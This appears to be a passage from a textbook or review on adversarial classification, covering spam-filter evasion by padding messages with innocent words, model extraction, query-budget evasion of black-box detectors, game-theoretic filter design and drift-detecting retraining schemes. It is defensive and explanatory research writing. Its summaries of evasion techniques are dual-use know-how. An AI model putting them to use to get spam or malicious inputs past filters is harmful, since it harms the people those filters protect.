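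A spammer can use fewer queries per message by searching for words that work in many messages. Lowd and Meek describe a simple method in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one dictionary word at a time, and keeps any word that gets the message delivered. A longer search also ranks the words by how much they help. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

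| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries: words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words that the search finds | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

On unaltered test mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek then padded spam with up to 100 words found by the simpler search. Naive Bayes let through 63 per cent of the spam it had previously blocked, while maximum entropy let through 99.8 per cent. A defender who chose the filter with the lower error on unaltered mail would have picked the one that did worse under attack.

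### How much secrecy helps

In these experiments, the spammer could see the filter's verdicts. A spammer who can't see them has to guess, and guessing can backfire. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using so many of them.

Educated guesses worked better, but the first row of the table overstates how well a spammer would probably do, because it shows the best result for each filter from four collections of ordinary English. With words chosen by comparing news reports with spam, the attack took 112 added words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With words from old internet discussion groups, it took 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Without feedback, a spammer can't tell which collection to use. Secrecy therefore made messages much longer, but it did not make the attack impossible.

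Spammers can guess which words are common in everyone's mail, but they are less likely to know the name of someone's street or the jargon of their job. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to give little weight to words in a person's vocabulary that an attacker could guess. The proposal would suit a filter trained on one person's mail better than the shared Hotmail filters.

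Hardt's group warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a German project that asked the public to donate data to help work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

Their main result is that secrecy can increase the defender's errors. The school in the earlier example wants pupils from homes with at least 101 books and sets its cut-off at 200 because it expects families to buy up to 99 more. If it keeps the cut-off secret and families believe it is 190, those with 101 to 189 books buy just enough to reach 190, and those with 190 to 199 buy none. The school then wrongly rejects every applicant whose family started with 101 to 199 books, even though the guessed and real cut-offs disagree only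 about homes with 190 to 199.

Ghalme's group define the price of opacity as the error with a secret classifier minus the error with a public one. It can be large, but it is sometimes negative, meaning that secrecy reduced the error. Secrecy increases the school's error because the school relies on deserving applicants to adapt correctly. Few people adapt their ordinary email to a spam filter, so a spammer's wrong guess about the filter usually helps the defender.

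Li and Vorobeychik cite their own earlier proof that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a type of classifier, an opponent with unlimited queries can also reverse-engineer it to any precision in polynomial time. An opponent who wants only to evade a classifier may need to learn less about it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends Lowd and Meek's approach beyond linear classifiers without reconstructing the boundary between the classes.

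*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how to copy small trained neural networks from their output labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals over 98 per cent of the time, but the method assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any input. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same researchers, shows that one step of such copying can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper. These results don't guarantee that an opponent can copy a large network in practice, but they give the defender little reason to rely on secrecy.

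### Limiting what an opponent can learn

A defender who can't keep a classifier secret can still make it harder to probe, but Lowd and Meek doubt that giving some wrong answers on purpose would help much, because a spammer can repeat each test. If a filter has an independent 20 per cent chance of reversing each answer, a spammer who sends every test 15 times and takes the majority answer will be wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The filter would also misclassify a fifth of the mail it could have classified correctly.

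Defenders usually do better to remove the attacker's feedback. Spammers can put an invisible image or a silent sound file in a message, and a request for the file tells them that someone has opened it. Graham-Cumming advises defenders to stop these files from loading. Stein's group describe a cycle in which attackers change their methods only after they notice that a defence is working. According to *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*, the defender has control until then. Blocking messages silently can therefore gain time, although a spammer with an account on the same mail service can check its inbox to see whether messages are getting through.

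Limits on queries work best when failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose this formula for the cost of probing a classifier:

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

Queries that the classifier flags as bad may get an account suspended. At the time of the study, Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At least half of the queries in the existing attacks the study examined were flagged, so those attacks would soon have run into such limits.

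The limits might not have stopped an attacker who planned for them. In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, an existing attack used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. Debenedetti's group designed a version that used 311 queries, of which only 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, it would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Whether needing 12 accounts deters an attacker depends on how hard they are to open.

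Two later works question how much such savings help attackers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then block the sender or ask a person to investigate. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) focuses on the other term in the formula, noting that stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which may be expensive in total. Both objections depend on someone monitoring the queries, so they are weaker if an opponent can buy or copy the classifier and test it in private, where nothing limits or records the attempts.

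### When the attack costs more than it earns

An attack that works may still not be worth carrying out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of customers' dogs. This would occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* turns this into a general condition that the average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Choosing victims can be the hardest part. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

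The objection is strong for attacks that need separate work on each victim, though automation can change that. It is much weaker for spam, where one discovery works for many messages. If a search costs S, each delivered message is worth g and padding it costs c, the search pays for itself after S/(g − c) messages. In the worked example g − c is 16, so a search of 3,000 queries at 1 unit each pays for itself after 188 messages. If half of the queries also led to a penalty of 100 units, the search would cost 153,000 units and pay for itself after about 9,600 messages. That would stop someone with a few hundred messages to send but not someone with a million. Similarly, for real mail, Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

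The defender can also make evasion harder by reducing how much any one word counts. If an innocent word lowered the score by 0.2 instead of 1.5, the spammer in the example would need 25 words, which would cost more than delivery is worth. Lowd and Meek tried a milder version, training their maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights. Spammers then needed 60 to 100 per cent more words and up to three times as many queries. The filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected that even smaller weights would make it less accurate on mail from people who weren't attacking it.

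## The contest as a game between defender and opponent

In the attacks described so far, the spammer searched for a weakness in a fixed filter. But a defender who can predict how a spammer would react to each possible filter can choose one accordingly, and the spammer may then reconsider in turn. Game theory studies choices like these, where the result of each party's choice depends on what the other does.

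Suppose an opponent can attack through channel A or channel B. With an undetected attack, the opponent gains 3 on A or 1 on B, and the defender loses the same amount. The defender can inspect only one channel at a time, and an attack on an inspected channel gains nothing. The table gives the opponent's average gain.

| Defender inspects | Opponent attacks A | Opponent attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 |
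| Always B | 3 | 0 |
| A three times in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Four ideas from game theory apply to this example:

- A best response is the action that pays a party most, given what the other party does. If the defender always inspects A, the opponent's best response is to attack B.
- A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither party can gain by changing strategy alone.
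- In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding.
- A minimax strategy is the one that makes a party's worst possible loss as small as it can be.

This game has no Nash equilibrium if neither party randomises. If the defender inspects A, the opponent attacks B. The defender would then do better to inspect B, but in that case the opponent would do better to attack A. The defender's best fixed choice is to inspect A every time, for a loss of 1.

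The defender can reduce the loss by randomising. If they inspect A with probability p, an attack on A gains 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. When p is 3/4, both attacks gain an average of 0.75. With any other p, the opponent could gain more than that by attacking one of the channels. In equilibrium the opponent also randomises, attacking A one time in four, so the defender loses an average of 0.75 whichever channel they inspect.

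This works only if the opponent can't see each random draw. An opponent who knew which channel was being inspected would attack the other and gain 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3, or 1.5 on average, more than if the defender always inspected A. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies such a setting, in which the defender draws a classifier at random but people see it before they respond. A spam filter that picks a threshold at random and keeps it for a year has a similar weakness, because a spammer can find the threshold by probing. To stay unpredictable, the filter would have to draw a new threshold for each message.

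### What each side can see

The leader-follower game fits situations where opponents can study a defence before they act. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe two systems that US security forces have used. ARMOR schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to flights. Both rest on the assumption that attackers can watch for long enough to learn how often each target is protected. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) gives a digital example, in which a public program contains the exact threshold for accepting data, so an adversary can read the threshold before submitting anything.

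Nash equilibrium fits better when neither side can observe the other's strategy before acting. Korzhyk's group gives the example of undercover officers, who may be too difficult or expensive for attackers to watch.

What the defender should do can depend on which model applies. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a game whose payoff table lists the defender's payoff first in each cell, then the opponent's.

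| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender gets 1 more from a than from b, whatever the opponent does. If both move at once, the defender therefore plays a, the opponent plays c, and the defender gets 1. If the defender can instead commit publicly to choosing between a and b by a coin flip, the opponent gets 0.5 on average from either c or d, and the defender gets 2.5 on average if the opponent chooses d. Playing b slightly more than half the time would make d the better choice for the opponent.

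Committing first gives no such advantage in the inspection example, where the opponent gains exactly what the defender loses. In finite games of this type, called zero-sum games, the Nash, leader-follower and minimax approaches all give the same answer. Korzhyk's group also proved that in many security games that aren't zero-sum, every leader-follower strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. This holds if any patrol that can protect a group of targets can also protect just some of them. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. But the result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as spammers do.

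The models also differ in what each side needs to know. A defender who moves first has to know what the opponent wants, but the opponent only has to see the defence. In the Nash model, the opponent must also know what the defender wants, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

Minimax is most useful when the two parties' interests are almost exactly opposed, or when the defender knows too little about the opponent to predict their response. Card fraud is close to the first case if the bank must reimburse customers for whatever the thief takes.

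### A filter that anticipates the spammer

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which each party tries to maximise its average payoff. In simplified notation, the payoffs are

defender's payoff = Σ P(x, y) × [U(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

spammer's payoff = Σ P(x, y) × [U′(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is a message as first written, y is its true class, A(x) is what the spammer sends, and C is the filter's decision. U and U′ are the values the defender and the spammer place on that decision. W is the cost of the spammer's changes. V is the cost of measuring the features the filter uses, which is negligible for email but can be large in counter-terrorism, where gathering information may take many staff. Legitimate senders don't react to the filter, so for their mail A(x) is x.

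Dalvi's group did not try to compute a Nash equilibrium for the whole game because the number of possible filters is too large. If a filter looks for only 10 words, there are 1,024 combinations of words that a message could contain and 2^1024 ways of deciding which to block. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that an opponent would play perfectly. Instead, they worked through three moves:

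1. The defender trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter.
2. The spammer finds the best response to that filter.
3. The defender finds the best response to that spammer.

For the second move, the spammer needs the cheapest disguise that gets a blocked message delivered. Suppose that the message scores higher than the blocking threshold by an amount called the gap, and that change i costs Wᵢ and lowers the score by Lᵢ. The spammer's problem is then to

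minimise Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ Lᵢδᵢ ≥ gap,

where δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 otherwise. The spammer sends the disguised message only if it costs less than delivery is worth.

Choosing the best-value change first doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose the gap is 5 and the spammer can add any of three words. Word A lowers the score by 4 and costs 2, word B lowers it by 5 and costs 3, and word C lowers it by 2 and costs 1.50. A is the best value, but it doesn't close the gap alone, and adding C, the cheapest remaining word, brings the total cost to 3.50. B would close the gap by itself for 3.

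This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi's group solved it approximately by rounding the scores to whole numbers and building up from smaller problems. The cheapest way to lower the score by w using the first i changes is the cheaper of two options:

- leave out change i, and lower the score by w using the first i − 1 changes;
- pay Wᵢ for change i, and lower the score by the remaining w − Lᵢ using the first i − 1 changes.

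For the third move, the defender has to correct only one set of probabilities, those of seeing each message as spam. The corrected probability of message x′ is

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

In the earlier worked example, the easiest disguise was to add four innocent words, which lowered an advertisement's score from +5.0 to −1.0, below the blocking threshold of zero. Naive Bayes delivers the disguised message, but the anticipating filter also allows for the possibility that a spammer altered it. Without one of its innocent words, the message would score +0.5 and naive Bayes would block it, so a spammer had a reason to add that word. The anticipating filter therefore includes the probability of the original advertisement when it calculates the probability that the message is spam.

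Checking every possible original would take too long. Dalvi's group proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some message, it is also the easiest disguise for every message partway between the two. Changing one word of x′ at a time is therefore enough to find all the words that might be part of a disguise. In the experiments, the filter's sum included only the originals that differed from x′ by one word. This underestimated the total but worked well.

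### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi's group tested the filter on the Ling-Spam collection, which has 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 units for each delivered message. The defender scored 1 for each correct decision, −1 for each missed spam and −10 for each blocked legitimate message.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
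| No attack | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words at 1 unit each | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words at 0.1 units per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms at 1 unit each | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes, while the anticipating filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had before the attack. The defender's average payoff per message with naive Bayes was 0.93 without an attack and 0.66 when the spammer added words. With the anticipating filter, it was 0.94 against the same attack. Synonyms got fewer messages past naive Bayes than added words did, but the anticipating filter was worse at recognising them.

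Naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages in every case. The anticipating filter blocked one under the synonym attack and none under the others. It made fewer false positives despite being more suspicious because of how it models the spammer. In its model, a spammer who is able to disguise a message would never send one that naive Bayes blocks, so a message that looks like obvious spam is probably legitimate.

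### Why the repeated game did not settle

Dalvi's group also had the two sides respond to each other over repeated rounds, with the spammer attacking by adding words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and found the best attack on that model. The defender then used a filter that anticipated the attack. That filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

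The cause was a cycle in the spammer's vocabulary:

1. The spammer adds words that are rare in spam.
2. These words become common in spam, so the next model no longer treats them as innocent.
3. The spammer stops using them and adds other words.
4. The original words become rare in spam again, so the model treats them as innocent and the spammer goes back to them.

The inspection example can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose the defender always inspects the channel the opponent used last, and the opponent notices this and attacks the other one. The opponent's gains then alternate between 1 and 3 and average 2, so the defender would lose less by always inspecting A. Inspecting A at random three times in four would end the cycle, because the opponent would gain nothing by switching. In the spam experiment, each side chose a single best response every round instead of randomising. Dalvi's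 group left open when repeated games of this kind reach an equilibrium.

### Two spammers the filter does not expect

The low number of missed messages depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer believes the defender is still using plain naive Bayes. Each player also adapts only once, as Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*.

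A spammer who knew about the anticipating filter could beat it by adding more words than are needed to beat naive Bayes. In the worked example, five innocent words would bring the advertisement's score to −2.5. With four, the score would be −1.0 and naive Bayes would still deliver the message, so a spammer trying to beat naive Bayes would have had no reason to add the fifth. The anticipating filter would therefore find no original that could have led to this message, and would deliver it as naive Bayes does. The extra word would reduce the spammer's profit from 16 to 15.

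A filter that followed its model exactly would also deliver spam from a careless spammer who didn't disguise the advertisement. Disguising it is profitable, so the model assigns zero probability to a spammer sending it unchanged. About a fifth of the spam in Graham-Cumming's collection used no tricks. The defender could also run naive Bayes and block whatever either filter blocks, but this would bring back the two false positives.

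The Ling-Spam experiment could not reveal either problem because the simulated spammer always behaved as the filter expected.

### Models that assume less

The filter can depend less on its assumptions if it includes uncertainty about the spammer. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) simulate the spammer's decision many times, each time drawing the spammer's payoffs, costs and beliefs from a range that the defender considers plausible. If the spammer turns message x into x′ in 300 of 1,000 simulations, the filter counts x with a weight of 0.3, whereas in Dalvi's model the weight is always 0 or 1.

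Naveiro's group tested this on 4,601 emails with a spammer who could add at most one word. They varied the gap between the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked and the estimate the defender assumed. The new filter did about as well as one that treated the defender's assumption as certain when the gap was small, and better when it was large. Its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent throughout, but allowing for much more uncertainty than there really was made it less accurate.

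Dritsoula and colleagues computed the equilibrium that Dalvi's group had avoided, though for a game with different payoffs. Their attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour, earns a reward that depends on the pattern, and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects the attack. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms. This extra penalty means the game is not zero-sum, but the attacker cannot influence it, so the best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game.

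With ten possible patterns there are 1,024 classifiers, but the defender loses nothing by considering only 11 of them, each of which flags every pattern whose reward to the attacker reaches a certain threshold. In most cases the defender has to choose among the thresholds at random, because an attacker who knew a fixed threshold could stay just below it. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates normal users, but only in the patterns with the highest rewards.

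In this model, attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them. That assumption fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it but, as Dritsoula's group acknowledge, not a spam message that is blocked before anyone sees it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) drops the assumption. It also allows for several types of attacker with different aims, when the defender doesn't know which type sent a given input.

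The equilibrium still requires both sides to randomise. The defender chooses a probability of detection for each kind of input, and the classifier applies it by drawing random numbers. For example, to flag a kind of transaction with a probability of 30 per cent, it can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each transaction and flag the transaction if the number is below 0.3. Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the defender's equilibrium strategy is always a minimax strategy, even if the attacker can observe the defence first.

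Another group of models keeps the leader-follower order but lets the two sides have separate goals. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) cite the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details. This isn't the exact opposite of wanting a filter to classify email correctly. They write the defender's problem as

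minimise over w: the maximum of F(w, θ) over all θ in S(w)

Here w stands for the filter's settings, θ for the opponent's choice of data, F for the defender's loss, and S(w) for the set of the opponent's best responses to w. This kind of problem is called bilevel because one optimisation problem contains another.

The opponent may have several responses that are equally good for them but harm the defender to different degrees. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) distinguishes two ways of modeling this choice. In an optimistic model, the opponent picks whichever of these responses is best for the defender, and in a pessimistic model, whichever is worst. A pessimistic model is still milder than minimax, where the opponent picks the most harmful response available even if another would serve their own goals better.

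### The price of planning for the worst

A minimax strategy limits the defender's loss against the strongest opponent, but a simpler strategy can do better against a weaker opponent. In the inspection example, inspecting A three times in four concedes 0.75 whatever the opponent does. Always inspecting A would concede only 0.5 to an opponent who chose a channel by flipping a coin, and always inspecting B would concede nothing to an opponent who had no access to A.

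In spam filtering, planning for too strong an opponent can increase false positives. The spammer in the worked example could add at most 20 innocent words, which would lower the advertisement's score to −25. To be sure of blocking it, the defender would have to block every message with a score of −25 or more. A friendly note with ten innocent words and no suspicious ones would score −15, so the filter would block that too.

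Benfield and colleagues measured this kind of drawback on real mail. They trained filters on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on later years. They also trained some of the filters on artificial spam generated by a model of the opponent. Until 2001, these filters generally did worse than an ordinary one, probably because the artificial spam didn't resemble the spam of the time. They did better in later years, when spam had changed more.

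The amount of artificial spam made a large difference. In the best filters' training data, it was equal to only 5 or 7.5 per cent of the real spam. Filters that used 25 per cent did worst in every year but one. The group attribute this to giving the opponent so much influence that the data no longer reflected reality.

An opponent modelled without limits may also produce data that no real spammer would send. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message warning that the recipient's account "has been compromised". Changing this to "is in danger" and rewording the link got the message past a simple filter. A string of random letters evaded the filter even better, so an unrestricted opponent would choose it, although it would be useless for stealing passwords.

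They therefore required each altered message to stay close to the original in meaning, as measured by a language model that represents texts as vectors. When they trained the filter from 100 random starting points, its performance varied much less than it did without the restriction. Of the three limits they tried, the loosest consistently gave the worst median performance.

The gain in performance is less certain than the gain in consistency. When the group compared their filter with others, they reported the best of several settings for each test year, but a defender could not have known in advance which setting would be best. They suggest choosing the limit by comparing known attacks with their original versions, but point out that defenders are unlikely to have earlier drafts of a spam message.

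People may also fail to react in the way that pays them most. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, describe two ways in which this can defeat a classifier that expects best responses:

- Over-defence means guarding against changes that people don't make. If no family buys extra books, the school that raised its cut-off from 101 to 200 rejects every deserving applicant with 101 to 199.
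- Under-defence means failing to guard against changes that are larger than expected. A family with 50 books should give up, because buying 150 more would cost 3.00 and a place is worth only 2. If the parents are anxious enough to buy them anyway, the school admits an applicant it wanted to reject.

The group trained classifiers to expect best responses and tested them on simulated people who sometimes behaved differently. Across six data sets, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points lower than with people who behaved as expected. On the spam data it fell from 83.9 to 78.4 per cent.

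Lv's group also trained classifiers using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. On the spam data, this classifier was 89.3 per cent accurate with people who departed from best responses and 82.9 per cent accurate with people who didn't. The first figure may be too high, since the simulated people's departures came from the same kinds of bias that the classifier was trained to handle. The second is only 1 percentage point below the accuracy of the classifier built for best responses, so in this case allowing for less calculating opponents reduced accuracy only slightly when they were fully rational.

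## What retraining on new data can and cannot repair

A defender whose filter has stopped working can collect the spam that gets through, label it and retrain the filter. *Trident* (2026), a work on malware detection, describes periodic retraining on new samples labeled by experts as that field's main answer to concept drift. Most makers of spam filters once thought statistical filters would end the cat-and-mouse game with spammers because the filters adapted, Zdziarski (2008) recalls in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, but the game resumed.

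Retraining can fix a weakness that opponents have been exploiting, but the defender has to notice it first, and the opponents will look for another.

### Noticing that the inputs have changed

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) explains that two classic drift detectors, DDM and EDDM, monitor how often the classifier makes errors and how far apart the errors are. Both need correct labels, which cost money and, in fraud detection, often arrive late. Other detectors compare new inputs with the training data, without using labels. These raise many false alarms, because inputs can change a lot without making the classifier less accurate.

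Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier built a compromise called MD3, which counts the inputs that fall near the boundary between the classes, where the classification is uncertain. It works when a few informative features drift and the rest don't change, because the features then give conflicting evidence. An opponent who has probed the classifier can send only inputs that it accepts with confidence, so the count doesn't rise and MD3 misses the attack.

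Retraining also cannot help when attacks match legitimate inputs on every available feature. Suppose legitimate inputs have a 1 for each of two features and malicious inputs have a 0 for both. If the classifier checks both features, an opponent must learn to set both to 1. The attack is then identical to a legitimate input, and no classifier that uses only these features can separate them. If the classifier checks only one feature, the attack is easier, but the opponent can't learn about the other feature by probing. Many attacks will still have a 0 for that feature, so the defender can retrain the classifier to use it.

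A classifier that is harder to evade may also be harder to repair. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, compare preventing evasion and recovering from it to two ways of guarding a valuable object: thicker vault walls delay a thief, while an alarm helps the owner respond once a theft is under way.

### A classifier that holds back half its evidence

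Sethi and Kantardzic turned this idea into a design called Predict-Detect:

1. The defender ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and deals them alternately into two sets.
2. A prediction model, trained on one set, decides what happens to each input. A detection model, trained on the other, runs in secret.
3. The defender tracks how often the models disagree. If disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, experts label the next batch of inputs.
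4. If accuracy on that batch has fallen, the defender retrains both models.

An opponent who probes the system sees only the prediction model's decisions, and so learns to imitate only half of the features. The resulting attacks fool the prediction model but often not the detection model, so the two models disagree more often.

Researchers can't test this on ready-made data sets, because adversarial drift depends on the classifier in use. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore simulated an opponent who probed each new classifier, discarded the less promising attacks and then sent the rest. Half of all inputs were malicious, so a classifier that missed every attack would be about 50 per cent accurate. The table gives average accuracy over five rounds of attack on two of their four data sets.

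| Method | Phishing and ordinary web pages | Mouse movements of bots and people | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 50.7% | 54.8% | none |
| MD3 | 62.4% | 54.9% | 0–2% |
| Predict-Detect, keeping the same two sets of features | 93.1% | 96.5% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, dealing the features again after each attack | 94.7% | 96.8% | 5% |
| Label everything, retrain when accuracy falls | 95.7% | 97.6% | 100% |

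Predict-Detect came within a few points of full labelling with about a twentieth of the labelling effort. On the mouse data, MD3 detected no attacks.

Splitting the features into new sets gave slightly better accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where an opponent can probe them. An opponent who kept notes over several rounds might learn them all. Sethi and Kantardzic found no record of such an attack, but they advise defenders to keep the same sets as long as they still work.

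Disagreement between models also helps experts decide which inputs to label when attacks are rare. In a test with artificial data, 10 per cent of inputs were malicious and the experts could label a tenth of each batch. Malicious inputs made up 43 per cent of those they labelled when they gave priority to inputs on which the models disagreed, compared with 10 per cent when they chose at random, so there were far more attacks to retrain on.

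The design needs enough informative features to train two good classifiers, and it hides only what an attacker could learn by probing. The simulated opponent had no other source of information. Real spammers can also study ordinary mail, as the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments did by taking words from news reports. Real spammers could therefore imitate features that the prediction model ignores.

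*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers an opponent who knows a tenth of the defender's training data and uses it to build substitute models to practise on. To succeed, a malicious file must pass the malware classifier and also avoid being among the most unusual files, usually 500, that a drift detector selects for human analysts. Some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector. A second model with a different design can therefore hinder even an opponent who knows some of the training data.

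### How long a repair lasts

Suppose that the defender updates the classifier every T days, that each update closes the current gap, and that the opponent then needs d days to find a new one. If T is longer than d, then

share of time exposed = (T − d)/T

| Time between updates | Opponent needs 3 days | Opponent needs 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90% | 80% |
| 7 days | 57% | 14% |
| 3 days | 0% | 0% |

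Making the classifier twice as hard to probe hardly helps a defender who updates it monthly, but removes most of the exposure for one who updates it weekly.

Shorter retraining cycles also make each discovery worth less. In the earlier worked example, the spammer recovered the cost of a 3,000-query search after delivering 188 messages. With a 30-day cycle, the spammer has 27 days to deliver that many. With a 7-day cycle, the spammer has only 4 days, and would lose money by searching if they delivered fewer than 47 messages a day.

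Most of the model's simplifications understate the defender's exposure. It assumes that labels are available at once. If they take 5 days and updates are weekly, the update on day 7 has no labelled examples from a gap that opened on day 3, so the gap stays open until day 14. The system is then exposed for 11 days in 14, or 79 per cent of the time. The model also assumes a single opponent who starts searching only after each update. With many opponents, d is the time that the fastest one needs, and an opponent with another gap in reserve needs no time. A real update also does not always close a gap completely, and it may open others.

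An exposed system isn't necessarily losing much, since a gap may let through only a few kinds of attack. The defender can also update as soon as they detect an attack instead of waiting for a fixed date. If the opponent takes d days to find a new attack after each update, and the defender takes r days to detect and repair it, the system is exposed for r/(d + r) of the time. With d = 3 and r = 1, that is 25 per cent.

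### Whether repeated retraining settles down

A defender might hope that the updates will shrink until the classifier needs no more. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this happens. In their model, the defender deploys a classifier with settings θ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θ), computes the settings G(θ) that are best for those data, deploys them, and repeats the process. At a stable point, G(θ) equals θ, so the classifier is already the best one for the data that result from deploying it.

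They proved that for any two settings θ and θ′,

distance from G(θ) to G(θ′) ≤ ε × (β/γ) × distance from θ to θ′

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If ε × β/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and every round of retraining brings the classifier closer to it. If ε × β/γ is 0.5, settings that start 8 units from the stable point are at most 4 units away after one round, 2 after two and 1 after three.

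Without such a limit on the reaction, retraining may never settle. Perdomo et al. give the example of a defender who predicts an outcome with a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A defender who predicts 0 observes a 1, retrains and predicts 1, observes a 0, and so on forever. The squared error is 1 every time. Always predicting one half would reduce it to 0.25, but retraining never reaches that prediction.

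Opponents who make best responses can react just as abruptly. The spammer in the worked example adds four innocent words to bring an advertisement's score down to −1.0. If the defender lowers the blocking threshold from 0 to −0.99, the same message still gets through. If the defender lowers it to −1.01, the spammer adds a fifth word and the score drops to −2.5. A 0.02 change in the threshold therefore moves the score by 1.5, and a smaller change across the same point would move it just as far, so no value of ε is large enough to cover this case.

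Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that this kind of jump can prevent a stable point from existing at all. Even when a stable classifier exists, it isn't always a good one. The school that judges pupils by the books in their homes wants families with at least 101 books, and families will buy up to 99 more to get in. Suppose that every number of books is equally common, every family reacts, and the school later learns how many books each family started with. If the school starts with a cut-off of 101 and keeps retraining, it will raise the cut-off to 150 and can then stop. It will still admit families that started with 51 to 100 books, whereas a cut-off of 200, which is also stable, would keep them all out.

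Now suppose that one family in ten never buys extra books. Retraining raises the cut-off to 148, one book at a time. By then, the only families with 101 to 147 books are deserving ones that didn't react, so on these data the school does best to lower the cut-off to 101 and admit them. The other families then buy just enough books to reach 101, and retraining starts to raise the cut-off again. Dalvi's repeated spam game went through a similar cycle.

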